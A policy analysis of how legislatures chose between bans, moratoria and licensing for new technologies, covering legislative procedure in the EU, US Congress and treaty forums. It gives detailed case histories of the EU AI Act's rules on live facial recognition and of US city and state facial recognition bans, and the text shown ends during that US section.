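# Ban or regulate: how legislative fights over facial recognition, autonomous weapons and gene editing ended, and what they predict for frontier AI

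## Bans, moratoria, licences and the ways they are enacted

When a new technology alarms people, lawmakers can ban it, pause it, or allow it under conditions. They have faced that choice many times since the 1970s, when biologists halted some of their own experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different organisms) until they could judge the danger. The same choice later arose over gene-edited crops, heritable genome editing (altering the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that later generations inherit the change), weapons that pick and attack targets without a human operator, and police use of facial recognition. It now arises over frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. The European Union and several American states already have laws on these models, and campaigners are asking for a pause, a ban or a licensing system.

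Supporters of bans tend to hold that some uses are wrong or too dangerous under any conditions, and that conditions weaken once an industry or a police force depends on the technology. Supporters of regulation answer that a ban prohibits good uses along with bad ones and may drive the work to places with no rules. Others want neither, usually because they think existing law covers the harm or because the harm is still speculative. Much of the fighting is over definitions, exceptions and deadlines, since those determine what a law permits, whatever its title.

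### What a drafter can choose from

Two questions sort the options. What is the rule if nobody acts? And who must prove what in order to change it?

| Form | Rule if nobody acts | Who must prove what to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Unlawful, with no end date | Supporters of the technology must persuade lawmakers to repeal the rule |
| Ban with exceptions | Unlawful outside the listed uses | A user must show that the use fits the list; adding to the list takes new law |
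| Moratorium (a ban meant to be temporary) | Unlawful until a date arrives or a stated condition is met | With a date, supporters of restraint must win a second vote; with a condition, supporters of the technology must show that it holds |
| Licence | Unlawful for each applicant until an authority gives permission | The applicant must satisfy the authority, which may later withdraw the permission |
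| Duties of disclosure and care | Lawful | A regulator or an injured person must show a breach, usually afterwards |
| Voluntary commitment | Lawful | Nobody; a firm may drop its promise, at some cost to its reputation |

A ban and a licensing scheme both start by prohibiting an activity. Lifting a ban requires the legislature to change the law for everyone, while under a licensing scheme an official can approve a single applicant. A scheme whose standard is impossible to meet is in effect a ban, and one in which the authority never refuses a licence is little more than a register.

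The burden of proof matters most when evidence is thin, as it nearly always is for a new technology, because whoever carries the burden then tends to lose. Under a licensing system, a developer who cannot show that a product is safe cannot put it on the market. Under a duty of care, which obliges developers to take reasonable precautions, the same lack of evidence favours the developer, because the regulator cannot show that the product is dangerous. Supporters of licences think developers should carry the burden when harms would be irreversible. Opponents reply that no inventor can prove the absence of harm, so a strict enough licence would block every new product, including those that would have replaced something worse.

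Moratoria differ in a similar way. A moratorium that lasts "for three years" lapses in a deadlock, while one that lasts "until scientists agree that the method is safe" continues. If the text names nobody to certify that agreement, the second kind is hard to tell from a ban.

### One ban, five clauses

Suppose a city council plans to vote on a one-sentence ban, "The police department shall not use drones for surveillance." The department flew 400 drone missions the year before, all of which the ban would have prohibited. During drafting, council members add five clauses.

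1. A definition. "Surveillance" means recording and storing images of identifiable people. In 220 of the missions the drone only streamed live pictures to officers, so those fall outside the ban.
2. A list of exceptions. Police may record in order to find missing people or to investigate a serious offence, meaning any offence that carries three years in prison. Of the 180 missions left, 30 were searches for missing people and 100 were investigations of that kind.
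3. An authorisation procedure. A police captain approves each excepted flight in writing, or within 48 hours afterwards if the matter is urgent. This takes no missions out of the ban, but the person who decides whether a case fits the list now works for the department.
4. A sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Here the date is three years off.
5. An opt-in for lower governments. A borough council may add further uses in its own area. Two boroughs add traffic and crowd monitoring, which accounts for 35 more missions.

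That leaves 15 of the 400 missions unlawful, and only for three years. Strictly speaking, the sunset clause has also turned the ban into a moratorium.

Each clause has a plausible purpose. Without a definition, a drone that photographs a damaged roof might break the law. Few council members want to defend a ban that stops police from using a drone to look for a lost child, and a review after three years seems prudent. These clauses don't always loosen a ban. An ordinance with the same five parts would forbid about 370 of the 400 missions if its definition covered live viewing, its only exception were for missing people, a judge had to approve each flight before take-off, the sunset clause ended the exceptions but not the ban, and the exceptions applied only in boroughs that voted for them.

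### Who can block

Most new technologies are lawful until someone forbids them, so anyone who can block a law can keep them lawful. Once a ban is in force, the same people can block its repeal. If the ban has a sunset clause, however, it lapses if legislators deadlock over renewing it. How much this matters depends on how many people can block a decision, which differs a good deal between a city hall and a treaty conference.

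**The European Union.** The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes nearly all EU laws. The elected Parliament and the Council, where ministers of the member states sit, must adopt the same text for it to become law (Council of the EU, *The ordinary legislative procedure*). They usually agree on that text in trilogues, closed negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission that the EU treaties do not mention. *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025), a briefing for members of the Parliament, counts 973 such meetings between 2019 and 2024.

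A committee adopts the Parliament's mandate for a trilogue, and a tenth of all members can force the full chamber to vote on it. Members challenged 20 of the 187 committee mandates of those years and defeated none. The negotiators then work through a document with four columns, one for the position of each institution and one for the compromise. They settle the final wording of definitions and exceptions in the fourth column, out of public view. The deal goes back for a single vote in committee and then to the full Parliament. Members may still propose amendments there, but they seldom do, because passing one would reopen the talks with the Council. Del Monte also cites researchers who give two other reasons, the strength of the negotiators' mandates and the harm an amendment could do to future deals.

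So a majority of the Parliament can block a law, though doing so at the last vote has serious drawbacks. No single government can block one. According to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*, a law needs the support of 15 of the 27 member states, which together must have at least 65% of the EU's population. Blocking a law on population alone takes at least four states, and an abstention counts as a vote against. A few large countries that dislike a ban can therefore insist on exceptions without voting no. The Commission also has some influence, since it can withdraw its proposal in exceptional circumstances.

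**The United States Congress.** A federal bill can fail at more points than an EU proposal, most often without being voted down. Committee chairs choose which bills their committees will take up, out of far more than they could handle, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress*. In the House of Representatives, the majority party's leaders then decide which bills reach the floor. The Senate's leaders have no such power. The majority leader can ask for unanimous consent to take up or even pass a bill, but a single senator's objection defeats the request.

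Senate leaders therefore check for objections before bringing up a bill. A senator who intends to object can place a "hold", a notice to the party leader, usually by letter. Leaders can ignore holds but mostly honour them, because the senator could otherwise use up days of scarce floor time (Oleszek 2017, *"Holds" in the Senate*). Robert Dole, the Republican leader, received 2,655 hold requests between 1985 and 1996, about 220 a year. A bill on a technology that few voters follow is easy to hold, since the leader has little reason to spend a week on it.

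The other way through the Senate is cloture, a vote to end debate, which takes 60 of the 100 senators. Democrats will have 56 seats from January 2027, as Greene (2026) reports in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*, so they will need at least four Republicans. Budget bills are exempt from the 60-vote rule, but their contents are strictly limited. A plan by one Democratic and one Republican senator would let bills with support from both parties pass by simple majority. Mesa (2026) notes in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle* that the plan itself needs 67 votes. After both chambers agree on one text, the president, who will be Donald Trump until January 2029, can veto it, and an override takes two thirds of each chamber.

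**Yearly spending laws.** Congress can restrict what federal agencies do through appropriations riders, which are conditions in the laws that fund agencies that stop them from using money for a stated purpose. The rules of both chambers discourage members from writing new policy into spending bills but allow them to limit spending, and the difference can depend on phrasing. *Limitations in Appropriations Measures* (Saturno 2023) gives an example from a bill for the 1910 budget year. The chair ruled out of order an amendment requiring that all material bought under the bill be American-made, but the House then allowed an amendment that barred spending on material that was not.

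A rider can turn a licensing requirement into a ban. If an activity needs an agency's approval and a rider denies the agency money to review applications, no applicant can get a licence, even though the licensing law is unchanged. The American rule against heritable genome editing works this way. Opponents of a rider have to remove it in committee or on the floor, vote down a bill that funds much of the government, or persuade the president to veto that bill. Congress also has to renew the rider each year, because courts presume that a provision in a yearly spending act changes the law for that fiscal year only, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regular Appropriations Acts* (2021). Executive branch lawyers sometimes conclude that a rider exceeds Congress's power and does not bind the executive, as Stiff (2020) describes in *Congress's Power Over Appropriations*.

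**Treaties.** A treaty conference normally adopts its text by two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority picks another rule. Disarmament talks usually choose consensus, which lets any state block a text by objecting. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026), published by the UN's disarmament office, distinguishes consensus from unanimity, because a state can dislike much of a text and still let it through by not objecting. Supporters of the rule argue that governments will not honour limits on their own defence that others imposed on them. Critics, with Mexico among the most vocal, say it gives every state a veto. The Conference on Disarmament, a UN-backed forum that works by consensus, has held no substantive negotiations for more than 25 years. The talks on autonomous weapons have run under the same rule.

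States frustrated by a stalled negotiation can move the treaty to another forum. In 1996 Australia took the nuclear test ban treaty from the Conference on Disarmament to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote. Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty, which covers sales of conventional weapons, did the same in 2013 after three states objected. For landmines and cluster munitions, like-minded governments set up negotiations outside the UN. Ebo and Prizeman trace all of these moves. The last large one produced the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which 122 states voted for. The weakness of this method is that a treaty binds only the states that join, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty.

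**City ordinances.** In an American city, a ban may need only a majority of a nine- or eleven-member council and, in many places, the signature of a mayor who can veto it. A campaign with a few dozen committed volunteers can realistically win. But the next council can repeal the ordinance by an equally small majority, and the state legislature can usually override it. An ordinance on police equipment also binds only the city's own departments, so in the invented city a county sheriff or a federal agent could still fly drones over the same streets.

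### Which cases, and which are missing

Two of the six cases concern biometric surveillance, one concerns autonomous weapons and three concern genetic engineering. In each, a sizeable group demanded a ban or a pause, an identifiable body had to respond, and its response, or its long failure to respond, left a public record. The cases cover all four procedures, and one case, the DNA moratorium of 1974, began outside any legislature. They are drawn heavily from Europe and the United States.

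The choice of cases has a serious weakness, because all six were public controversies. It leaves out restraint that happened without a campaign, such as an insurer declining to cover a product, a hospital ethics committee turning down an experiment, or a firm shelving a device after a bad meeting with its lawyers. It also leaves out technologies that might have alarmed people and never did. The six cases therefore cannot show how often alarm leads to restriction. Nor can they show that public alarm matters, since there is no case without it for comparison.

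This problem matters less for frontier AI than it might, because frontier AI is already a public controversy and the question is what happens once such a fight has begun. Six cases is still a small sample, and the cases are not independent. Campaigners, scientists and officials in the later fights knew how the earlier ones had gone, and some of them cited those fights as precedents.

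## Live facial recognition in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans police from using live facial recognition in public places except in listed cases. Lawmakers took four years to reach that wording. The idea began as a moratorium, then became a ban with exceptions, a ban without any, and finally a ban with exceptions again. Drafts of each version survive, so readers can see who wanted what and what they gave up to get it.

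Live facial recognition checks everyone who walks past a camera. Software turns each face into a set of measurements and compares these with a watchlist while the person is still nearby. EU law calls this "real-time" remote biometric identification, a term that also covers recognition by gait or voice. Police can run the same comparison later on stored footage, which the law calls "post" identification.

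A rule about watchlists limits whom the police may look for, but the software must still check every passer-by to find one missing child. A short watchlist therefore does little for people who object to being scanned, but a good deal for people who mainly fear that police will search for protesters. Much of the disagreement over exceptions comes from this difference in concerns.

### A pause that lasted a few weeks

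In January 2020 the European Commission was preparing a white paper on artificial intelligence, a policy document that comes before a legal proposal. Stolton's *EU Commission Mulls Facial Recognition Ban In AI ‘White Paper’* describes a leaked draft that raised the possibility of banning facial recognition in public places for three to five years. The ban would have applied to both companies and public authorities while experts worked out how to assess the technology and manage its risks. It would have conflicted with German plans to install facial recognition at 134 railway stations and 14 airports.

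The pause had little support inside the Commission even then. The draft set out five regulatory options, and the pause was not part of the three its drafters thought most likely. They also warned that a ban might hold back the technology. By February the Commission had dropped the pause. The Irish Times' *EU backs away from call for blanket ban on facial recognition tech* (2020) cites one person familiar with the draft, who said the Commission's departments had never seriously discussed the pause. Another said the "security community" opposed a ban because it considered facial recognition a good tool.

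The Commission's white paper of 19 February 2020 did not mention a moratorium, as Statewatch's *EU backtracks on plans to ban facial recognition* noted at the time. However, according to SCL's *European Commission outlines strategies for data and artificial intelligence*, the Commission's position was that existing law already prohibited remote biometric identification in general and allowed it only in exceptional, justified cases. It promised a broad debate about which circumstances, if any, might justify such exceptions.

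The April 2021 proposal for the AI Act banned police from using live identification in publicly accessible places except where "strictly necessary" for one of three purposes. These were searching for specific victims of crime, including missing children; preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; and looking for suspects in any offence on the EU's arrest-warrant list with a maximum sentence of at least three years. That list has 32 categories, including fraud and forgery. The ban did not cover private users such as shops and stadiums, which remained under data protection law.

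In an opinion of 18 June 2021, the EU's data protection authorities called for a general ban on automated recognition of people in publicly accessible places. They rejected the Commission's premise that a list of exceptions could make the practice acceptable. The opinion was not binding, but it gave campaigners an official source to cite.

### Wider exceptions or none

The governments moved in the opposite direction. In the Council, interior ministries wanted leeway for their police, and France pressed hardest. Investigate Europe (2025), a team of journalists, obtained more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors. According to the minutes for 18 November 2022, the French representative insisted that the exclusion of security and defence from the law "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland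 and Bulgaria later supported the French position.

The Council settled its own text on 6 December 2022. Ceraulo and Reis (2023), in *CDT Europe’s AI Bulletin*, list the changes to live identification:

- Threats to critical infrastructure and to people's health became grounds for using it.
- Police could use it to investigate any offence with a sentence of at least five years.
- Border control areas no longer counted as publicly accessible places, so the ban did not apply there.

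The Council also exempted police and migration authorities from registering their AI systems in the public EU database. Ceraulo and Reis, who work for a digital rights organisation and wanted a ban, expected Germany to keep pressing for a stricter text.

In Parliament the main supporters of a full ban were the socialists, the liberals of Renew Europe, the Greens and the Left, backed by Amnesty International and European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups. The centre-right European People's Party (EPP) was less willing. Its negotiators still signed the draft deal containing the ban, which all seven political groups backed, according to EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023). After losing a committee vote on 11 May 2023, the EPP won a concession that would let police search recordings with a court's permission. Agence Europe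 reported that the other groups were therefore surprised when the EPP raised exceptions for live use again in the full chamber.

The EPP's amendment would have allowed live identification to find missing people, prevent a terrorist attack and detect criminals wanted under a European arrest warrant. Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch EPP member, defended such exceptions as realistic and targeted. Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's vice-president for digital policy, also wanted exceptions for cases such as terrorism and missing children, according to Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates* (2023). Patrick Breyer of the Pirate Party replied that members who supported biometric surveillance were handing present and future authoritarian governments a weapon.

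On 14 June 2023 MEPs kept the full ban by 335 votes to 235. They also rejected, by 327 to 233, an EPP recital (an explanatory passage in a law) on the benefits of live identification in extraordinary circumstances. The whole text then passed by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso (2023) report these counts in *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces*.

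Many EPP members were in Italy that day for Silvio Berlusconi's funeral, and a journalist suggested to the party's leader that this explained the defeat, according to Brussels Signal (2023). That is unlikely. Parliament had 705 seats, and 620 members voted or abstained on the whole text, so about 85 were absent. Even if all of them had come and opposed the ban, it would have passed by 335 to 320.

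The 499 votes overstate support for the ban, though, because most EPP members accepted it to get a law they otherwise wanted. In the vote on the ban itself, four in ten of those voting for or against opposed it, and the Council's negotiators could see that.

Parliament's text deleted the three exceptions. It also removed the words "for the purpose of law enforcement", which extended the ban to private users. It prohibited analysing recorded footage from public places unless a judge had approved the analysis and it was strictly necessary for a targeted search connected to a serious crime that had already taken place.

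### What Parliament got for its ban

Parliament softened its proposed ban early in the trilogue. Akin's *Progress on Biometric Identification in the Draft EU AI Act Negotiations* (2023) dates the reported breakthrough to 3 November 2023. Parliament would allow live identification in exceptional cases in return for several concessions, including a longer list of prohibited AI uses. According to Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions* (2023), police could look for suspects in listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least five years. They would have to register the system and assess its effect on fundamental rights beforehand, and a judicial authority would have to approve each use, within 48 hours afterwards if necessary.

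Parliament's side of the bargain was a set of bans that the Commission had not proposed. They covered:

- building facial recognition databases by collecting face images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras;
- sorting people by biometric data to infer their politics, religion, race or sexual orientation;
- reading emotions at work and in schools.

The governments then sought better terms. According to minutes from late November obtained by Investigate Europe, France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary asked for a longer list of crimes, and Greece demanded that prisons and border zones be exempt from any ban. In a document dated 24 November, France asked that police keep the ability to search for people involved in violent extremism or posing a terrorist risk by signs of their religious beliefs or political opinions, such as a badge.

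The last round of talks began on 6 December 2023. Spain, which then chaired the Council, wanted to finish before the 2024 European elections. One official told Investigate Europe that negotiators had talked all night and were exhausted when they turned to the prohibitions at six in the morning. They also had to settle the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models in the same sessions.

The new bans survived, but narrowly wherever they affected the police. Parliament had wanted to prohibit emotion recognition by police and border authorities too, and the final ban covers only workplaces and education, with an exception for medical and safety reasons. The ban on biometric sorting contains a carve-out for law enforcement. Parliament's ban on predicting crime had covered predictions based on a person's location and past criminal behaviour. The final one applies to predictions about individuals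 that rest solely on profiling or personality traits, and it leaves out software that predicts where crimes will happen, as Fair Trials' *Partial ban on ‘predictive’ policing and crime prediction systems* points out. Police had little stake in emotion recognition at work or in schools, so the governments could concede those bans cheaply. (The Act also bans social scoring and some kinds of manipulation, which the Commission had proposed from the start.)

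| Text | Live identification | Suspects police may look for | Recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked draft, January 2020 | Forbidden for three to five years | None | Same pause |
| Commission, April 2021 | Banned for police, with three exceptions | Anyone suspected of an offence on the 32-item arrest-warrant list with a maximum sentence of at least three years | Allowed, with duties |
| Council, December 2022 | As above, with wider exceptions and border areas left out | Also suspects in any offence with a sentence of at least five years | Allowed, with duties |
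| Parliament, June 2023 | Banned for everyone, no exceptions | None | Banned unless a judge approves a search over a serious crime |
| Final Act, 2024 | Banned for police, with three exceptions that need a national law | Anyone suspected of one of 16 offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years | Allowed, with duties |

In March 2024 the European Parliament passed the final text by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary. The text was much closer to the Commission's proposal than to the position Parliament had taken nine months earlier.

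### What police must do under Article 5

Suppose police want to find a man suspected of armed robbery and expect him to pass through a certain railway station. *Article 5* sets these conditions, roughly in the order the police would meet them.

1. Their country must have a law that permits live identification. The Act leaves each member state free to use all of the exceptions, some or none, and the national law must specify which purposes and which offences it covers. The government has to send that law to the Commission within 30 days of its adoption.
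2. The purpose must be one of three. Police may search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may try to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a terrorist attack that is a "genuine and present or genuine and foreseeable" threat. Or they may look for a suspect, as here.
3. The suspect's offence must appear in *Annex II* and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in that country. The 16 entries include terrorism, murder, rape, kidnapping, drug trafficking, environmental crime and armed robbery. Fraud was on the Commission's list but is not on this one.
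4. The force must assess the system's impact on fundamental rights, covering who will be affected and what could go wrong, and enter the system in an EU database. In an emergency it may register late. The emergency clause does not extend to the assessment.
5. A judge, or an independent administrative authority whose decisions are binding, must approve this particular use and confine it to the necessary time, place and people. In an emergency police may start first and ask within 24 hours. If the answer is no, they have to stop at once and delete the data and the results.
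6. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, and they cannot arrest him on the strength of a match alone.
7. They must notify the national data protection authority and the authority that supervises AI products. Those bodies report to the Commission every year, and the Commission publishes combined figures.

The Commission's 2021 proposal already required a national law and prior approval. The negotiations added the impact assessment, the registration, the 24-hour limit and the duty to delete, and halved the list of offences.

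The European Parliament's December 2023 press release, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, described the deal in somewhat stricter terms than the published law. It referred to "prior judicial authorisation" and a "specific and present terrorist threat", but the Act also allows authorisation by an administrative body and use against a foreseeable threat.

The bans took effect on 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which interpret the conditions fairly strictly. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* goes through them. Police cannot escape the ban by building a short delay into a live system. They can use the emergency procedure only when getting approval first is objectively impossible. Two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

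Under the guidelines, the ban does not cover a shop that scans faces on its own behalf to catch thieves, because the shop is not enforcing the law on behalf of the police. The shop still has to follow the Act's rules for high-risk systems and data protection law. The ban also does not cover searches for missing people in countries that treat them as an administrative matter rather than a criminal one.

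### Recordings and national security

The Act classes identification from recordings as high-risk, which means it is legal under conditions. Police need approval from a judge or an administrative authority, but they can request it up to 48 hours after the search, even without an emergency. They need no approval for the initial identification of a potential suspect. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024), by Alice Giannini and Sarah Tas, questions whether it makes sense to regulate recordings less strictly than live identification. Stored footage covers more people than a live feed, and police have more time to analyse it. People deciding whether to join a demonstration may worry as much about being identified from footage six months later as about live cameras.

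That objection seems right about the effect on protesters. There is a case for the distinction between live and recorded use, since a live match can lead to a street stop within minutes, leaving little time to catch an error. But this supports strict rules on live use without justifying lenient ones on recordings.

Many of the high-risk rules, due in August 2026, have also been delayed by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amendment adopted that July. According to DLA Piper, the rules for biometrics and law enforcement now start on 2 December 2027. That is almost three years after the ban on live identification took effect. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*, written before the delay, argued that states could not use recordings in this way until they had updated their national laws. Police forces that already search recordings under older laws are unlikely to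 agree.

The national-security exclusion goes further than any of the exceptions because it takes an activity out of the Act. Police or anyone else using live facial recognition for national security need no judge's approval, assessment or registration, and they are not limited to the listed crimes. The exclusion applies "regardless of the entity carrying out those activities", so it also covers private contractors. A source in Parliament told Investigate Europe that this was one of the toughest battles and that Parliament lost it.

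The size of the gap depends on who decides what counts as national security. Investigate Europe warns that police could now freely monitor climate protests by invoking national security. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told the journalists that the EU's Court of Justice took a narrow view of the term in telecoms data cases in 2020 and 2022, requiring governments to justify their claims and keeping private companies under EU law. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, expects the exemptions to matter little because national constitutions still protect fundamental rights. Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel is less hopeful, because oversight mostly begins after the violation and the people affected are often in no position to complain. A court could well reject a government's claim, but only if somebody finds out about the surveillance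 and sues.

### Whether the exceptions emptied the ban

Critics think the ban is weak. Giannini and Tas argue that the Act created a framework for widespread live identification. They say "targeted" is vague enough that police in a terrorism case could stretch it to people who are not suspects. They also object that the 16 offences have no common definitions, so the same conduct may justify live scanning in one country but not another. Rape, for example, has different legal elements in different member states. Another complaint is that police systems are registered in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see. Douwe Korff, a professor of international law, adds in Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act* (2024) that the Act does not require police to notify the supervisory authorities when they request approval, so those authorities may learn of an operation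 only after it ends.

Defenders answer that police in the EU previously had no common limits on live identification, and that the Act now restricts what any of the 27 countries can allow. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the overlapping requirements leave very little room for lawful use.

The defenders' claim about the earlier law is only partly true. A 2016 directive on data protection in policing already allowed police to process biometric data only where strictly necessary and authorised by law. Many countries, including Italy and the Netherlands, merely copied that provision into national law. The EU's data protection board considers a copied provision too vague to authorise biometric processing, so in its view live identification was already unlawful in those countries. Giannini and Tas worry that the AI Act could weaken this protection, because it takes precedence over the directive's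 rule for live identification. However, police had not always followed the existing rules. Brussels police had been secretly using facial recognition for some time, according to Belgian press reports cited by Brussels Signal, although campaigners said Belgian law gave the police no basis for it. For such a force, the Act adds safeguards by requiring a judge, a register and a deadline.

The critics' case is also weaker than it looks because the exceptions for police have no effect until a national parliament passes a law allowing their use. Police in a country without such a law are under a full ban on live identification, the same ban on police use that the European Parliament voted for in June 2023. Investigate Europe wrote, just before the bans took effect, that governments would within days have the power to track citizens in public spaces. That was fair for national security but wrong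 for ordinary policing. Supporters of live scanning have to win a vote in each country, and the ban stays in place if a parliament deadlocks. EDRi has adjusted its campaign and reminds its members that any state can also extend the ban to private users or prohibit searches of recordings.

The Act's weak point is its distinction between live and recorded footage, as events in Hungary illustrate. In March 2025 the Hungarian parliament outlawed marches such as Budapest Pride and allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Attendance is a petty offence punishable by a fine. It is not one of the 16 offences and falls far short of the four-year threshold, so under Article 5 police could not lawfully scan for participants live. If they filmed the march and searched for the faces in a database the following week, the ban would not apply, and the Act's conditions for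 recordings were not yet in force. Other EU law might still prohibit this. The European Parliament's 2023 text would have prohibited both methods in this case, since it allowed searches of recordings only for serious crimes and with a judge's approval.

The 2026 amendment also prohibited two practices that no police force had asked to keep. It banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material, as AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a note by Slovenia's communications regulator, explains. Both bans were set to start on 2 December 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

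## Facial recognition bans in American cities and states

The United States has no federal law on police use of facial recognition, so cities and states have written their own. San Francisco's Board of Supervisors passed the first ban in May 2019, barring every city department, including the police, from using the technology. Oakland, Berkeley, Boston, Portland and Minneapolis followed within two years, and their bans still stand. Virginia and New Orleans also passed bans, but in 2022 both replaced them with laws that let police use the software under conditions.

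### Why cities went first

Mehrotra (2019), in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*, traces the ordinance to the false arrest of Denise Green, a driver whose car a licence-plate reader had misidentified as stolen. Facial recognition played no part in her case, and the ban was a small part of the ordinance, which mostly set up a licensing system for surveillance equipment of all kinds. A department that wanted new cameras or trackers had to publish an impact report and then win a vote of the board, which had to find that the benefits outweighed the costs. Departments could not apply to use facial recognition at all. The sponsor's fact sheet, Peskin's *“Stop Secret Surveillance Ordinance” & Facial Recognition Ban*, justified the difference mainly by the software's higher error rates for women and people of colour.

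The San Francisco police had little to lose from the ban because they had stopped testing the software in 2017, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Use of facial recognition technology banned in San Francisco*. They objected to the paperwork, expecting the licensing rules to take up two to four full-time employees. Joel Engardio of Stop Crime SF, a residents' group, also opposed the ban. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition surveillance technology* records that he agreed nobody should use the technology yet but expected it to improve, which is an argument for a moratorium. The board passed the ban by 8 votes to 1.

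Cities also copied from one another, which saved them a good deal of drafting. Berkeley had adopted a surveillance licensing ordinance in 2018, and San Francisco modelled its own on it and added the ban. Berkeley then took up the ban, as the City of Berkeley's *Adopt an Ordinance Amending Berkeley Municipal Code Chapter 2.99* (2019) explains. ACLU of Northern California's *Model Legislation for a Ban on Facial Recognition (or Other Surveillance Technology)* offered nearly the same wording to any council that wanted it. (The ACLU, the American Civil Liberties Union, has been the most persistent campaigner for these bans.)

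### What the ordinances forbade

The San Francisco Administrative Code makes it unlawful for a city department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" facial recognition or any information that comes from it. The ban has no exception for murder investigations or missing children. It does not cover private businesses or the parts of the airport and port that federal agencies regulate.

The first version of San Francisco's ban went further than intended. The San Francisco Administrative Code defines facial recognition as any automated process that helps to identify or verify a person by their face. That includes the face unlock on modern phones, so city employees with new iPhones were breaking the law. In December 2019 the San Francisco Board of Supervisors voted 11–0 to let departments own devices with built-in face recognition as long as nobody uses the function (*Acquisition, Retention, and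 Use of Surveillance Technology*, 2019). The same amendment gave the city 30 days to correct a violation before anyone could sue.

Boston's council passed its ban unanimously in June 2020. The ordinance also bars city officials from asking another agency to run a search for them, though police may use a match that another agency sends unprompted. Portland, Oregon, passed two ordinances that September. One banned city departments from using facial recognition, and the other barred private businesses from using it in places open to the public, such as shops and hotels, and let people sue for $1,000 per day of violation.

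Some of the bans had gaps from the beginning. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition Despite Bans* (2021) reviewed 17 of them and cited local officials who said their police could still act on facial recognition results from elsewhere.

### Four states that took other routes

Washington State chose regulation from the start. Senator Joe Nguyen, who sponsored its March 2020 law, also worked for Microsoft, which had called for rules of this kind. Agencies must publish a report on each system before using it, hold public meetings, train their staff and let outsiders test the software. They need a warrant to track someone live, except in an emergency. Police cannot treat a match alone as probable cause, the level of evidence they need for an arrest. The state's ACLU branch wanted a moratorium and opposed the bill. It later had partial success, because the law let local governments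 set stricter rules. In June 2021, a month before the state law took effect, King County, which includes Seattle, banned its own departments from using the technology.

The Massachusetts legislature tried to pass a near-ban. Its police reform bill of December 2020 would have allowed only searches of the driving-licence database, and only with a warrant or in an emergency. Governor Charlie Baker, a Republican, sent the bill back and said he would not sign it with that clause. He cited two convictions the technology had helped secure, one of a child sex offender and one of an accomplice to a double murder. The House had passed the bill by 92 votes to 67, well short of the two thirds needed to override a veto, so lawmakers had to bargain. Under the version Baker signed on 31 December, police need a court order. A judge can grant one if the search is relevant to a criminal investigation, which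 is easier to show than probable cause.

In 2021, both chambers of Maine's legislature unanimously passed a bill that bars public bodies from using facial recognition except for a few listed purposes. Police who have probable cause to believe that an unidentified person in a picture committed a serious crime may ask the FBI or the state's motor vehicle bureau to run a search, but they cannot buy or run the software themselves. People can sue over violations.

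California's law was narrower, banning facial recognition only on the cameras that police officers wear or carry, starting in January 2020. During the campaign for it, the ACLU ran photographs of the state's 120 legislators against a set of arrest photographs, and the software wrongly matched 26 of them. To get the bill passed, its supporters accepted a three-year limit. They tried to make the ban permanent in 2022 but failed, and it lapsed on 1 January 2023.

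### Virginia and New Orleans reverse their bans

Virginia's ban, which took effect in July 2021, stopped local and campus police from buying or using facial recognition unless the legislature expressly authorised them. It did not cover the state police, who kept their own image system, according to American Police Beat's *Virginia lawmakers lift ban on the use of facial recognition technology* (2022). Some local forces had used the technology regularly. The ban forced Fairfax County to close a system it shared with more than a dozen agencies around Washington, D.C.

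Eight months later the legislature voted to lift the ban. According to Insurance Journal (2022), the new law lets police use the technology to try to identify anyone they reasonably suspect of a crime, as well as victims, witnesses and unidentified bodies. They cannot use it for surveillance or monitoring. Scott Surovell, the Democratic senator who sponsored the bill, said he thought it would help police solve and prosecute crime more efficiently (Governing, 2022).

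Republicans had taken the House of Delegates and the governorship in the meantime, but the bill drew votes from both parties. The Security Industry Association's *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022) counts 31 Republicans and 23 Democrats for the bill in the House, and 11 Republicans and 16 Democrats in the Senate, including every Black senator. The association represents the companies that sell the equipment, and its claim that most members of each party voted yes is slightly overstated, since 23 is just under half of the 48 House Democrats.

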